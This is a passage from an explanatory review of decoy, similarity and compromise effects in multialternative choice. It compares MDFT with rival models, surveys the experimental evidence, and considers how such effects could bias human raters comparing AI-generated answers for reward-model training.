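| Attention on | A | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Economy | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

Each attribute the buyer considers favours one of the extremes, A or B. If the buyer considered only the two attributes, A's and B's preferences would be equal and opposite, their inhibition of C would cancel out, and C's preference would stay at zero, with one extreme always ahead of it. C can take the lead only if the buyer also considers something else, such as colour, which the model treats as noise.

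Inhibition changes the consequences of that noise. Suppose the buyer notices that C comes in a pleasant colour. C's preference rises, and because C has strong links to both extremes, it pushes A and B down together and leads them both. If the buyer instead notices something unpleasant about C, A and B rise together and split the choices that C loses. A and B are far apart and barely inhibit each other, so C's leads over them rise and fall together, and the formula for P(B) also applies to C. Inhibition therefore makes ρ large for the middle car in the compromise effect, just as attention switching does for the dissimilar car in the similarity effect.

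The predicted compromise effect is small. Usher and McClelland put C's share in Roe and colleagues' simulation at 37%, about 4 points above one third, whereas the attraction effect is 19 points. By the formula, a 37% share corresponds to a ρ of about .68. Usher and McClelland consider an effect of about 10 points, which their own model produces, more consistent with Itamar Simonson's 1989 experiments. Under the threshold rule and somewhat different parameters, including stronger inhibition, C's share rose to 48%, against 27% and 25% for the extremes. Without inhibition, the compromise effect disappears.

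The 37% also depends on a high level of noise. Roe and colleagues computed it with ten times the noise variance of their main similarity and attraction predictions. At the lower variance, their equations give C less than a third of the choices, because switching between economy and quality keeps putting one extreme or the other ahead. At the higher variance, A′ no longer reverses the order of A and B. The best-known predictions for the three effects therefore share their equations and most of their parameters, but use different amounts of noise.

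Simonson and Amos Tversky reported in 1992 that a middle car sometimes takes more share from one extreme than from the other, which they called polarization. Roe and colleagues reproduce this by placing the middle car, C, psychologically closer to extreme A than to extreme B. They leave the inhibition between A and C at .025 and reduce the inhibition between B and C to .01. A and C then get 35% each and B gets 30%. Stronger inhibition makes the preferences for A and C fluctuate more widely, and when average preferences are equal, an option with wider fluctuations is in the lead more often.

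As C moves along the line towards A, it stops being a middle option and becomes a second version of A, so the compromise effect is also predicted to turn gradually into a similarity effect.

### Parameters that give all three effects

Inhibition and noise affect the three predictions differently.

| Effect | Cause in MDFT | With more inhibition | With more noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction | a negative preference passed through an inhibitory link | stronger | somewhat weaker |
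| Similarity | attention switching | weaker | weaker |
| Compromise | inhibition acting on fluctuations | stronger | stronger |

This pattern implies that people with strong inhibition should show large attraction and compromise effects but small similarity effects. As support, Roe and colleagues cite results that Wedell presented at a conference in 1993.

It also means that a single explanation of all three effects needs enough inhibition and noise to help C, but not so much that B loses its advantage over A and A′. To see how wide that range is, Roe and colleagues checked all 484 combinations of 22 levels of inhibition and 22 levels of noise. All three effects occurred in the right direction across large regions of these combinations, so the theory does not depend on one finely tuned setting.

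The grid still has a problem with distance. According to Usher and McClelland, the compromise effect needs strong inhibition between C and the extremes, while the similarity effect needs fairly weak inhibition between A and A′. But if C is further from A than A′ is, as in the car example, the theory requires weaker inhibition between A and C than between A and A′. Roe and colleagues avoid this conflict by giving both pairs the same inhibition. Usher and McClelland do not claim that the conflict refutes the theory, since the two effects usually come from separate experiments with different products, and the middle option in one may be no further from its neighbours than the similar option in another. But they doubt that a single function of distance, applied consistently, would produce all three effects at the sizes found in experiments.

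## Rival explanations and tests of the inhibition account

Several later theories produce the attraction, similarity and compromise effects without inhibition that depends on similarity, so finding these effects in people's choices does not establish that inhibition causes them. A test of the mechanism needs cases where MDFT and its rivals make different predictions.

### Loss aversion in place of negative preferences

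MDFT's explanation of the attraction effect relies on the decoy passing on a negative preference. Usher and McClelland object that most neural network models rule this out, since a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. McClelland and Rumelhart had tried letting words pass on negative activation in their 1981 model of word recognition, but the resulting swings in activation soon wiped out the differences between the words. Once a few words became active, they pushed the rest below zero. The suppressed words then excited one another until all of them were active and began to inhibit one another again.

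The objection is weaker for small choice sets. A negative preference could represent firing below a resting rate, and the oscillation needs many options. With a memory of .94 and inhibition of .025, each step multiplies the preference that n mutually similar options share by .94 − .025(n − 1). This factor turns negative only with 39 or more options, and the oscillations grow only with 79 or more, both far above the four answers a rater might choose among.

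Usher and McClelland also argue that inhibition explains too few of the facts. In a 1989 experiment by Jack Knetsch, people who chose freely between a mug and a chocolate bar split 56% to 44%, but 90% of those who already owned one of the two kept it. Inhibition cannot explain this, because the mug and the chocolate inhibit each other equally. Busemeyer and Townsend explain it instead by giving the owned object a higher starting preference. But that advantage fades with deliberation, while drivers in New Jersey and Pennsylvania kept their existing type of car insurance for years. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, predicts a lasting attachment.

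Their alternative, the leaky competing accumulator, builds loss aversion into the comparison of options. A difference of d on one attribute counts as

z if it is a gain, and −(z + z²) if it is a loss, where z = ln(1 + d)

On attributes scaled from 0 to 1, a difference of 0.7 is worth +0.53 as a gain and −0.81 as a loss, while a difference of 0.05 is worth +0.049 or −0.051. Large trade-offs are therefore costly and small ones are nearly free. An option's input is the sum of its gains and losses against every other option, plus a constant. Its activation, a, then follows

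a(t + 1) = λ a(t) + (1 − λ) × [input − β × (sum of the other activations) + noise]

and the model resets any negative result to zero. The inhibition β is the same for every pair of options, however similar they are.

Usher and McClelland place A at (.15, .85), B at (.85, .15) and the decoy at (.1, .8). Their formula gives A an average input of 0.66 and B an average input of 0.51, because B has large trade-offs against two options and A against only one. In the compromise effect, both extremes receive the same penalty. The similarity effect still comes from attention switching, and it requires forgetting. When Usher and McClelland reduced forgetting by raising λ from .94 to .999, the dissimilar option's share fell to as little as 12%.

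Loss aversion has difficulty explaining why context effects also occur when nobody has anything to lose. Trueblood, Brown and Heathcote (2014), in *The Multiattribute Linear Ballistic Accumulator Model of Context Effects in Multialternative Choice*, review experiments in which people judged which of three rectangles was largest or which of three suspects was most likely to be guilty. All three context effects appeared in both tasks. A rater judging which answer is more accurate is in a similar position. The loss-aversion model could weigh disadvantages instead of losses, but Trueblood and colleagues caution that nobody had established whether it would then still explain consumer choices.

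### The dispute over stability and distance

Tsetsos, Usher and Chater (2010) resumed the argument in *Preference reversal in multiattribute choice*, where they analysed MDFT and a competing model. They showed that MDFT's preferences grow without limit for some parameter settings when deadlines are long. Jared Hotaling, Jerome Busemeyer and Jiyun Li replied that people normally stop when a preference reaches a threshold. In *Postscript*, Usher, Tsetsos and Chater (2010) accepted that this stopping rule makes the model more stable and less likely to predict that people choose a dominated option.

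Hotaling and colleagues also supplied the distance function that the 2001 theory had left open. It separates two directions in the space of attributes. Moving in the indifference direction trades one attribute for another, while moving in the dominance direction makes an option better or worse overall. A step in the dominance direction adds more distance. Berkowitsch, Scheibehenne and Rieskamp (2014), in *Rigorously Testing Multialternative Decision Field Theory Against Random Utility Models*, calculate the feedback matrix from this distance, D, as

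S = I − φ₂ exp(−φ₁D²)

where the exponential applies to each pair of options. An option's distance from itself is zero, so its memory is 1 − φ₂, and no inhibition can exceed φ₂. With a memory of .94 the ceiling is .06, which is also the limit that stability requires.

The car example shows how much depends on this rule. Suppose steps in the dominance direction count double, φ₂ is .06, and φ₁ is chosen so that the inhibition between A and C is .025, as in the 2001 paper.

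| Car | Straight-line distance from A | Distance with dominance doubled | Inhibition set by hand in 2001 | Inhibition from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A′ | 0.25 | 0.26 | .025 | .058 |
| D | 0.7 | 1.4 | .025 | .025 |
| C | 1.4 | 1.4 | .025 | .025 |
| B | 2.8 | 2.8 | .001 | .002 |

The rule reproduces the hand-set values for D, C and B almost exactly, but it more than doubles the inhibition between A and A′, which weakens the similarity effect. So the new distance justifies treating the decoy and the compromise car alike, but it does not resolve the conflict between the similarity and compromise effects.

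Hotaling and colleagues eased that conflict by letting the amount of noise differ between effects, arguing that the original experiments used different products. Trueblood and colleagues find this harder to accept for the experiments with suspects and rectangles, where similar materials produced all three effects.

Berkowitsch and colleagues extended the distance measure to any number of attributes, which comparing written answers would require. More recently, Tate and colleagues trained a neural network to learn each person's attention weights and attribute values within a many-attribute MDFT. They tested it on a game in which players choose only between attacking and withdrawing. Because inhibition cannot reverse a choice between two options, the game is a weak test of whether inhibition causes context effects.

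### Explanations based on attention, ranks and noise

In the multiattribute linear ballistic accumulator (MLBA), which Trueblood and colleagues proposed in 2014, options do not inhibit one another. Each preference starts at a random level and rises in a straight line, and the first to reach a threshold wins. The speed of the rise depends on comparisons with every other option, where a difference of d on an attribute contributes

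d × exp(−λ|d|)

The weight is larger for small differences because people take longer to tell similar values apart. With A at (4, 6), B at (6, 4), a decoy at (3.4, 6) and λ = .4, the comparison between A and B adds nothing to either. Comparison with the decoy adds 0.47 to A but 0.02 to B, because B's weighted advantage over the decoy and its weighted disadvantage almost cancel.

The similarity effect requires a smaller λ for advantages than for disadvantages, which works against the attraction effect. If λ is .2 for advantages and .4 for disadvantages, B's total is 1.09 and A's is 0.97. In the full model, a curved value scale that favours balanced options offsets this and brings A back up to 58% of the choices that go to A or B. In *Examining the mechanisms underlying contextual preference reversal*, Tsetsos, Chater and Usher criticise this "fine balance" because small changes in the attributes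 can upset it. Trueblood and colleagues tried 3,840 parameter combinations, and 348 of them produced the similarity effect, the compromise effect and three kinds of attraction effect together.

Trueblood, Liu and colleagues, in *Attentional Dynamics Explain the Elusive Nature of Context Effects*, explain all three effects by comparison time alone. A person compares two options at a time on one attribute. The better option gains preference at a rate equal to the difference, d, and the worse one loses it at the same rate. The comparison lasts exp(−λ|d|) on average, so people spend longer comparing similar values. With A at (0.4, 0.6), B at (0.6, 0.4), a decoy at (0.38, 0.58) and λ = 5, one comparison with the decoy on each attribute gives A an average gain of 0.036 and B almost none. If every comparison took the same time, A and B would each gain 0.04 and the attraction effect would disappear.

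To test this, the researchers asked people to name either the most similar or the most different pair of options on each attribute before choosing an investment. In the attraction experiment, the target took 55% of the choices between target and competitor after people had looked for similar pairs, and 47% after they had looked for differences. The compromise experiment fit the model less well, because the effect should have reversed after people looked for differences, but the compromise option still took 56%. The attraction result is hard to explain with MDFT, because the distances, and so the inhibition, should be the same under both instructions unless the instructions change how similar the options seem.

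*Multialternative Decision by Sampling* replaces the size of differences with a count of wins. Each step compares two values on one attribute and gives the winner one point, whatever the margin. When A and B are alone, each wins one of its two possible comparisons. With the decoy present, A wins three of its four and B wins two of its four. The model also assumes, from eye-tracking studies, that people examine similar values more often. The chance of evaluating a value v is proportional to the sum of

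exp(−α × |v − x| / |x|)

over the other values x on that attribute. This gives the compromise option its advantage, since all three options win two of four comparisons but the middle one gets evaluated most. The similarity effect arises because people overlook small differences, so A and A′ seldom win points from each other. An advantage of 10% wins only half the time.

In 2016, Andrew Howes and colleagues explained context effects differently, in an account they call computationally rational. In it, a person with stable preferences makes the best possible use of noisy information. The person estimates each option's value and observes which option is better on each attribute, both with some error. Those rankings carry information about value, so adding an option can change which choice has the highest expected value.

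As a simplified example, suppose each option is a gamble worth its probability of winning times its prize, and the person knows only how the gambles rank on probability and on prize. If each quantity is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, the lower and higher of two values have expected values of 1/3 and 2/3. With three gambles, the expected values are 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The gambles rank in the same order as the cars, with probability in place of economy and prize in place of quality.

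| Gambles on offer | Expected value of A | Expected value of B | Expected value of the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | .22 | .22 | |
| A, B and D | .38 | .19 | .13 |
| A, B and C | .19 | .19 | .25 |

The best choice is A when the decoy is present and C when C lies between the extremes. In the full account, the person also has a noisy estimate of each value, and the more accurate that estimate is, the less the rankings matter. On this view, the person's preference is fixed and context effects are errors in estimating it, which is why researchers have used the account to infer preferences from choices that context has influenced.

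### How well the models fit people's choices

Berkowitsch and colleagues tested MDFT against the logit and probit models, which value each option independently of the rest of the set. The logit model uses the same softmax formula that developers use to train reward models. In the first study, 30 students chose among sets of three digital cameras described by five attributes, with no camera dominated by another. MDFT fitted 73% of the students best, but after a penalty for its extra parameters, it described only 3% best and the logit model 83%. The researchers then gave another 30 students 72 new sets, chosen because the models' predictions for them differed most. MDFT and the probit model predicted these choices about equally well, while the logit model did worse than random guessing.

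The second study used sets designed to produce context effects. Forty-eight students first adjusted pairs of products until they found the two equally attractive, and later chose from each pair with a third product added. The target's share of the choices between target and competitor averaged 63% for attraction, 58% for compromise and 54% for similarity, though the last could be due to chance. This time MDFT fit 65% of the students best, even after the penalty, and the logit model fit 25% best. So a softmax may be adequate for ordinary sets of options but fail when the sets contain decoys or compromises.

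MDFT did less well when its competitors could also produce context effects. Trueblood and colleagues fitted MDFT and the MLBA to average choices among the criminal suspects, whom people judged from two eyewitness ratings. The figures are the share of variation in choices that each model explained, with MDFT's noise free to vary.

| Experiment with suspects | MLBA | MDFT |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction | 92% | 94% |
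| Similarity | 89% | 43% |
| Compromise | 94% | 47% |
| All three effects, same people | 86% | 32% |

Part of this gap may be unrelated to inhibition. In a separate experiment with only two suspects, people chose the one with more balanced ratings 58% of the time. The curved scale in the MLBA accounts for that preference, but the version of MDFT in the comparison had no such scale. Trueblood and colleagues suggest that adding one could improve its fit.

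*Multialternative Decision by Sampling* reports a third comparison, in which MDFT, the MLBA and the sampling model were indistinguishable on a measure of how well each would predict new choices. In the experiment, 503 people each made eight choices among consumer products, and the analysis excluded 150 who had picked a clearly inferior product in a control question. MDFT predicted the attraction effect well but underestimated the compromise and similarity effects. The MLBA and the sampling model predicted the compromise effect well but underestimated the attraction and similarity effects.

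None of these comparisons includes a version of MDFT without inhibition. Such a test is difficult with Berkowitsch and colleagues' formula because φ₂ controls both forgetting and inhibition. Their results support the idea that people evaluate options in relation to one another, but that idea is also part of every rival explanation.

### More time to decide

MDFT predicts that the attraction effect grows the longer people deliberate. In a 2012 experiment that Trueblood and colleagues describe, Jonathan Pettibone gave people 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds to look at consumer products before choosing. Both the attraction and compromise effects increased with time. The leaky competing accumulator, the MLBA and the sampling model predict the same pattern, so the result doesn't favor inhibition over other explanations. The effects would also grow with time if people simply guessed when rushed. The rational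 account could predict the opposite if extra time mainly made people's estimates of value more accurate.

The similarity effect offers a sharper test. According to Trueblood and colleagues, MDFT predicts that the effect shrinks with time when people attend equally to both attributes, and grows when they attend more to the attribute on which the dissimilar option is strong. The MLBA predicts growth. Trueblood and colleagues showed 47 students the ratings of three suspects for 1, 2 or 5 seconds, and showed another 47 three rectangles for 250, 400 or 800 milliseconds. The similarity effect grew with time in both experiments. A fixed bias towards one attribute would not easily reconcile MDFT with this result, because the added option resembled one alternative in half of the trials and the other in the rest. But the result is evidence about attention switching more than about inhibition. Trueblood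 and colleagues also acknowledge that one second may have been too short to read all the ratings.

### Predictions that depend on inhibition

At least one rival model without similarity-based inhibition also predicts violations of regularity, the stronger effect of range decoys, and the growth of the attraction and compromise effects with time. MDFT predicted in 2001 that people with a strong attraction effect would tend to have a strong compromise effect and a weak similarity effect, and Berkowitsch and colleagues found both correlations (r = .49 and r = −.53, respectively). The sampling model produces the same pattern if people differ in how much similarity guides their attention.

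MDFT's explanation of the compromise effect makes more distinctive predictions. It requires preferences for A and B to rise and fall together because both options compete with C. So people who pick A and then learn that it is unavailable should choose B next more often than C. Marius Usher, Anat Elhalal and McClelland ran this experiment in 2008, and people mostly chose C. Hotaling and colleagues answered that people who pick an extreme option may have been attending mainly to its best attribute, on which C comes second. This reply is plausible, but it relies on attention to explain the result, so the test still doesn't support inhibition.

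Another test of the same mechanism is to vary the distance between the compromise option, C, and the extremes. MDFT predicts a smaller compromise effect as this distance grows, because inhibition weakens, while loss aversion predicts a larger one. In Usher and McClelland's simulations, C's share rises from 33% to 42% as its distance from each extreme on each attribute increases from 0.15 to 0.35.

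The models differ on where A's extra choices come from in the attraction effect. When a good rival such as A′ becomes a dominated decoy, B's share falls by about 13 points in MDFT with its 2001 parameters, but only from 38% to 36% in the leaky competing accumulator. Two experiments that tested both effects on the same people provide a rough check. In Berkowitsch and colleagues' second study, the option without a close neighbour was chosen 38% of the time when the third option was a rival and 36% when it was a decoy. In Trueblood and colleagues' combined experiment with suspects, the figures were 43% and 42%. Neither study was designed to test this prediction, and MDFT with other parameters may predict a smaller drop. Still, A seems to gain mostly from its neighbour's loss of appeal and hardly at all from B.

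The most unusual prediction is that adding a second decoy, D′, that is worse than D can shrink or reverse A's lead over B. D′ acquires a strongly negative preference, which raises D, and D then helps A less or even suppresses it. With the earlier car values and equal attention, D alone gives A an average lead of 5.1 over B. Adding D′ at (0, 2) cuts the lead to 0.3 if D′ inhibits D at .025 but has no link to A. If D′ is at (0, 1.5), B leads by 1.3. The result depends heavily on distance, however. If D′ at (0, 2) also inhibits A at .025, A's lead grows to 9.2.

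*Multialternative Decision by Sampling* calls such a reversal improbable and notes that nobody had tested for it as of 2018. Written answers would suit the experiment. One group of raters could choose among a long answer, a short answer and two worse versions of the long one, the second worse than the first. Another group would see the same answers without the worst version.

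## When context effects appear, vanish or reverse

Whether context effects appear depends heavily on how experiments present the options. Most of the evidence concerns the attraction effect, which researchers find fairly reliably when numbers describe every option, and much less often when people have to look at the options, taste them or read about them. Raters have to read the responses they compare, so the experiments without numbers are the better guide to the context effects their choices may show.

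### The size of the original effect

In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets. Two numbers described each option. In one of the beer choices, the target cost $1.80 for a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, while the competitor cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. The decoy also cost $1.80 but had a rating of 40.

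The researchers found that decoys raised the target's share by an average of 9.2 percentage points, compared with students who didn't see one. The average was 16 points for television sets and only 2 for lotteries. Range decoys, like the one in the beer example, raised the target's share by 13 points, while frequency decoys raised it by only 4. Lowering the quality of a range decoy further made no difference.

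Two weeks later, 93 of the students faced the same choices without the decoys. The target's share fell only from 56% to 53%. Huber and colleagues suspect that many students repeated their earlier answers, which would hide part of the effect.

Later experiments confirm that the effect exists with numerical options, though it may be smaller than early reports suggested. Castillo used stricter controls and higher payments than earlier researchers and found a weaker effect than they had in choices between gambles. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) measured the effect in money and found that participants kept preferring the target until it cost 8% more than the competitor.

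### Judging rectangles

*Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood, Brown and colleagues, 2013) reports the rectangle experiments that loss aversion has difficulty explaining. The researchers showed students three rectangles in a row and asked which had the largest area. Height and width were the two attributes. A tall, narrow rectangle can have the same area as a short, wide one, and a slightly smaller copy of either can serve as a decoy.

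The students chose the target 51% of the time and the competitor 46%. In a second experiment, which tested the similarity effect, they chose the dissimilar rectangle 37% of the time and its equal-sized rival 32%. In a third, they chose the compromise rectangle 42% of the time and the extreme one 40%, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

These gaps are small, and the researchers could detect them partly because each student made 720 judgements. Even with range decoys, which worked best, 31% of the students showed no attraction effect. The same paper lists larger gaps from other tasks, such as drawing inferences from evidence, where people chose the target 56% of the time and the competitor 39%. Trueblood and colleagues suggest that the effects may shrink when people respond quickly, as they do with rectangles. Raters reading long answers respond much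 more slowly, so speed alone is no reason to expect a small effect.

### Numbers, pictures and words

*The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 38 studies, most of which failed to produce an attraction effect. In the first 19, people could see, taste or read about at least one attribute of the options. Depending on the study, they chose among fruits, jelly beans, hotel rooms shown in photographs, or films with short plot summaries. None of these studies found a significant attraction effect, and the decoy often made the target less popular. For example, the share of people who chose a full-strength grape drink fell from 53% to 39% when the options also included a diluted version, although chance could explain that drop.

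The researchers counted an effect only if it violated regularity, but a decoy can change the ratio of target to competitor choices without violating it. In the hotel study, 13% of people chose the decoy and the target's share fell from 70% to 67%, but among people who chose either the target or the competitor, the target's share rose from 70% to 77%. Averaged over the 19 studies, however, this second share fell from 52% to 49%, so measuring the ratio instead would not have revealed a consistent decoy effect.

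In further studies, Frederick and colleagues changed only how they presented an attribute. For example, some people read that a gamble had a 28% chance of winning, while others saw a wheel with 28% of its area shaded. The table shows how often people chose the target in these studies and in two that used descriptions from earlier research.

| Choice | What people saw | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
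|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, first study | percentages | 14% | 28% |
| | shaded wheels | 24% | 26% |
| Gambles, second study | percentages | 21% | 37% |
| | shaded wheels | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions | quality ratings | 33% | 57% |
| | photographs of the picture | 53% | 35% |
| Orange juice | quality ratings | 26% | 56% |
| | ratings and descriptions | 14% | 26% |
| | descriptions, which people then rated | 21% | 19% |
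| Restaurants | descriptions | 47% | 49% |

Numbers made a large difference. People who saw the wheels hardly ever chose the decoy, so they evidently noticed that it was worse, but it did not draw them to the target. The drop from 53% to 35% with the television photographs, which looks like a reversal, did not recur when the researchers repeated the study with about 4,000 web users. The larger study again found an attraction effect with ratings and none with photographs.

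The orange juice and restaurant studies come closest to a rater's task, because people read descriptions of the options. One juice was described as having a fresh, full flavour, and the decoy as tasting processed and slightly fermented. When a numerical rating accompanied each description, the decoy nearly doubled the target's share. Without those ratings, there was no attraction effect, even when people first turned the descriptions into scores of their own. In a separate study with television photographs, however, scoring the pictures before choosing produced a small effect, raising the target's share from 34% to 41%. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether people's own scores can take the place of printed ones, which matters for labelling tasks that ask raters to score each answer for accuracy or helpfulness before they pick the best.

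The restaurant result is less conclusive than it looks. About 100 people saw each set, so the 95% confidence interval for the decoy's effect runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 15. That range includes the 9-point effect found in 1982.

Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, tried 91 times to produce the attraction effect with 23 types of product and succeeded only 11 times. When words or pictures meaningfully distinguished the options, the effect appeared no more often than expected by chance. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2022), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, likewise describe the effect as robust with numerical options but rare with visual ones.

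### Conditions for the attraction effect

According to *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025), Huber, Payne and Puto replied to these failures in 2014 by arguing that the effect depends on four conditions. People must be nearly indifferent between the target and the competitor, easily see that the target beats the decoy, give the attributes similar weights, and neither strongly like nor strongly dislike the decoy.

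Some of the failed studies clearly broke these conditions. The decoys in Frederick and colleagues' studies included a mouldy orange, an earwax-flavoured jelly bean and a bottle labelled "Duck Fart Spring Water". The bottled water produced the only significant reversal in the 38 studies, cutting the target's share from 70% to 52%. The decoy's name may have put people off the other spring water. The fruit studies show the problem with differing weights. If half of a group loves apples and the other half loves oranges, the group looks indifferent, but each person has a firm preference that a bruised apple is unlikely to change.

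The conditions do not explain the results with gambles. In the first study, 86% of people who saw percentages preferred the competitor when there was no decoy, compared with 76% of those who saw wheels. The percentage group was further from indifference, yet only that group showed an attraction effect. Almost nobody chose the decoy in either version, so the dominance was clear in both.

A stricter test used films. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* reports that Trendl and colleagues met all four conditions in 2021 and still found an effect of zero. This result suggests that the four conditions are not sufficient, though they may be necessary. Trendl and colleagues concluded that the attraction effect may occur only with simplified laboratory options.

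Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993), in *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect*, studied choices among beers, cars and television sets. They found that the strength of the attraction effect depended partly on how meaningful the information was, how much people knew about the product and how involved they were in the task. If the same is true of written answers, experts and hurried crowd workers could respond differently to the same decoy.

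### Reversals and screen layout

A repulsion effect occurs when a dominated decoy makes the target less popular. Spektor and colleagues reported one in 2018, using rectangles like those in the 2013 experiments but arranged in a triangle instead of a row, and another in 2022 using bars. One explanation is that in some layouts people pay more attention to comparisons between dissimilar options. If layout alone can reverse a decoy's effect, the same answers could produce opposite biases in two labelling interfaces with different layouts.

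*The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* disputes these reversals and argues that the decoys may not have been asymmetrically dominated. Suppose the target is 10 units wide and 5 high, the competitor is 5 wide and 10 high, and the decoy is 10 wide and 4 high. The decoy is as wide as the target but shorter, and it is wider than the competitor, so by the usual definition only the target dominates it. But the students were judging area, and the decoy has an area of 40, while the other two each have an area of 50. Anyone who judges area accurately will therefore find the decoy worse than both.

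The researchers tested this idea by showing people pairs of shapes. With rectangles, people picked the better shape 8.5 percentage points more often when they compared the decoy with the target than when they compared it with the competitor. The researchers also designed star shapes and asked people to judge how much sand would fill each one out to a square. The difference for stars was 18 points, a much clearer case of asymmetric dominance.

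Other participants then saw three shapes in a triangle. With stars, the target took 53.7% of the choices between target and competitor, a small but clear attraction effect. With rectangles, it took 50.0%. The researchers also reanalysed the 2022 data on bars and found no reliable effect in either direction. These results cast doubt on the reversals, but they do not prove that asymmetric dominance caused the difference between stars and rectangles, because the tasks also differed.

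Layout still seems to matter. In a last experiment, 42 people rated how hard it was to compare two rectangles. They found it easier when the rectangles were side by side than when they were diagonal to each other. They also found the decoy easier to compare with the target than with the competitor, and the size of this difference depended on the layout. This may be why rectangles produce an attraction effect in a row but not in a triangle.

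### Decoys in every position

Most experiments test only a few decoys, so a null result may only mean that the researchers chose the wrong ones. *A map of decoy influence in multialternative economic choice* (Dumbalska et al., 2020) avoided this problem by testing decoys throughout the range of price and quality. People first looked at photographs of houses and guessed the monthly rent of each. They later saw three houses at a time, each with a new rent, and ranked them from best to worst value. House A was cheap and modest, and house B was expensive and attractive. The third house, the decoy, had one of 100 combinations of price and quality.

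The analysis covered 189 people, most of whom ranked more than 1,000 sets of houses. It found both attraction and compromise effects, which shifted the choice between A and B by about 3 to 5 percentage points. The effects occurred even though people preferred B about 70% of the time, so they evidently don't strictly require near-indifference. They also occurred with photographs, but each photograph came with a row of stars showing the person's own earlier estimate of the rent, which gave people something close to a numerical rating. The result is therefore consistent with the failures to find the effects with pictures alone.

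There was no similarity effect on average. However, people with strong attraction and compromise effects tended to have weak or reversed similarity effects, as Berkowitsch and colleagues also found. The average can therefore be zero even when different people show real effects in opposite directions.

The map also shows that a third house better than A on both price and quality made people more likely to rank B above A. The researchers could see this only because people ranked all three houses, including those they did not choose. When people rank several written answers, a longer and better version of A might likewise push A below B. If that ranking were then split into pairs, the pair containing A and B would have no record of the answer that helped put B ahead.

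### Applying the conditions to long answers

The restaurants, juices and films came with a few lines of text at most, while a rater may have to compare several pages. Carsten Eickhoff's *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (2018) comes closer to labelling work, since its crowd workers judged whether documents were relevant to a search. Eickhoff tested decoys and several other sources of bias, and found that such biases significantly lowered label quality when the task was not designed to account for them. Judging relevance is a narrower task than choosing the better of two long answers, so the decoy effect may differ in size between them.

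For ordinary sets of long answers, the experiments with words and pictures suggest an attraction effect well below the 9 points found in 1982, and perhaps none at all. A larger effect is most plausible when one answer is an obviously worse copy of another. Both predictions are inferences from experiments on consumer goods and shapes, and the four conditions help show where they could be wrong.

Annotators are likely to be nearly indifferent in many comparisons, because answers sampled from the same model are often close in quality. Any decoy effect should be easiest to see in these close pairs. If a decoy adds a fixed amount to A's score lead under the Bradley-Terry formula, the amount that raises A's share from 50% to 59% would raise a 90% share only to 93%.

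Dominance is much harder to see in text than in a pair of numbers. Two long answers can differ in accuracy, detail, tone, structure and length, and a rater has to read both closely to know that one is worse in every respect. Huber and colleagues expected dominance to matter less when options have more attributes, because it would be harder to recognise. Two independently written answers will seldom form a true decoy and target, since each will usually do something better than the other. Dominance is clearest when one answer is a near-copy of the other with an added error, a missing section or broken formatting.

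To favor A over B, a decoy D has to look worse than A more clearly than it looks worse than B. If raters gave every answer one exact overall score, this could not happen when A and B were equally good, because any answer that scored below A would also score below B. But raters compare answers imperfectly, and similar answers are easier to compare. Suppose D is identical to A except that it lacks the last step of a calculation. Nearly everyone will prefer A to D, but some will still prefer D to B because they like D's style. A near-copy of A could therefore work as a decoy even when the instructions ask only for overall quality.

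Raters are less likely to have similar weights, because some prefer short answers and others want detail. A sample that splits evenly between A and B may therefore contain few people who find the choice difficult. Written guidelines can bring the weights closer together, for example by telling everyone to put accuracy before style. If the 2014 conditions are right, such guidelines would reduce disagreement between raters but could also make them more susceptible to decoys.

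The last condition depends on the decoy's flaw. A slightly incomplete copy of A may make A look good by comparison. A copy that contains an insult or an invented source could instead make raters suspicious of A, much as the spring water's name may have done. A copy that raters like as much as A would produce a similarity effect.

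## What can distort a choice between only two responses

Raters often see only two responses at a time. Unless a developer took the pair from a longer ranking, there was no third response to act as a decoy, and inhibition alone cannot make the less attractive response the favourite. The label can still mislead, because the size of a majority depends on how similar the two responses are as well as how good they are, and a rater may already lean one way because of earlier screens.

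### Inhibition in a pair

With a memory of .94 and inhibition of s, subtracting B's preference equation from A's gives a single equation for A's lead, d:

d(t + 1) = (.94 + s) × d(t) + [V_A(t + 1) − V_B(t + 1)]

Inhibition appears only in the multiplier, k = .94 + s, where it acts like a slightly better memory. If the new evidence in the brackets favours A by an average of m per step, A's lead settles at an average of m/(1 − k) . If the evidence also varies with a standard deviation of σ, independently at each step, the lead ends up with a standard deviation of σ/√(1 − k²). The chance that A is ahead depends on the ratio of the two:

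average lead / standard deviation = (m/σ) × √[(1 + k)/(1 − k)]

The square root is 5.7 with the inhibition of .001 that Roe and colleagues use for dissimilar cars and 7.5 with the .025 they use for similar ones, so the ratio grows by a factor of about 1.3. A car chosen 80% of the time under the weaker inhibition would be chosen 86% of the time under the stronger, and the increase isn't much more than 6 percentage points for any pair. The factor grows over time, from only 1.01 after 10 steps to 1.16 after 50.

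These figures are derived from the model, not measured, and they assume a fixed deadline. If a rater instead deliberates until one preference reaches a threshold, stronger inhibition mainly speeds up the decision. The rater still chooses the better option more than half the time, though that share may fall slightly because the rater has considered less.

With a fixed deadline, a reward model fitted with Bradley-Terry would show a score gap about 30% larger between two similar answers than between two dissimilar ones with the same m and σ. It would still rank the answers within each pair correctly.

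### Similar pairs and large majorities

Similarity also has a much stronger effect on choices between two options, and this effect does not require inhibition. Mellers and Biagini (1994) had people compare each of two options with a common standard. The option that resembled the standard beat it by a larger majority than the other option did. Which option looked stronger therefore depended on the standard, even though every choice involved only two options.

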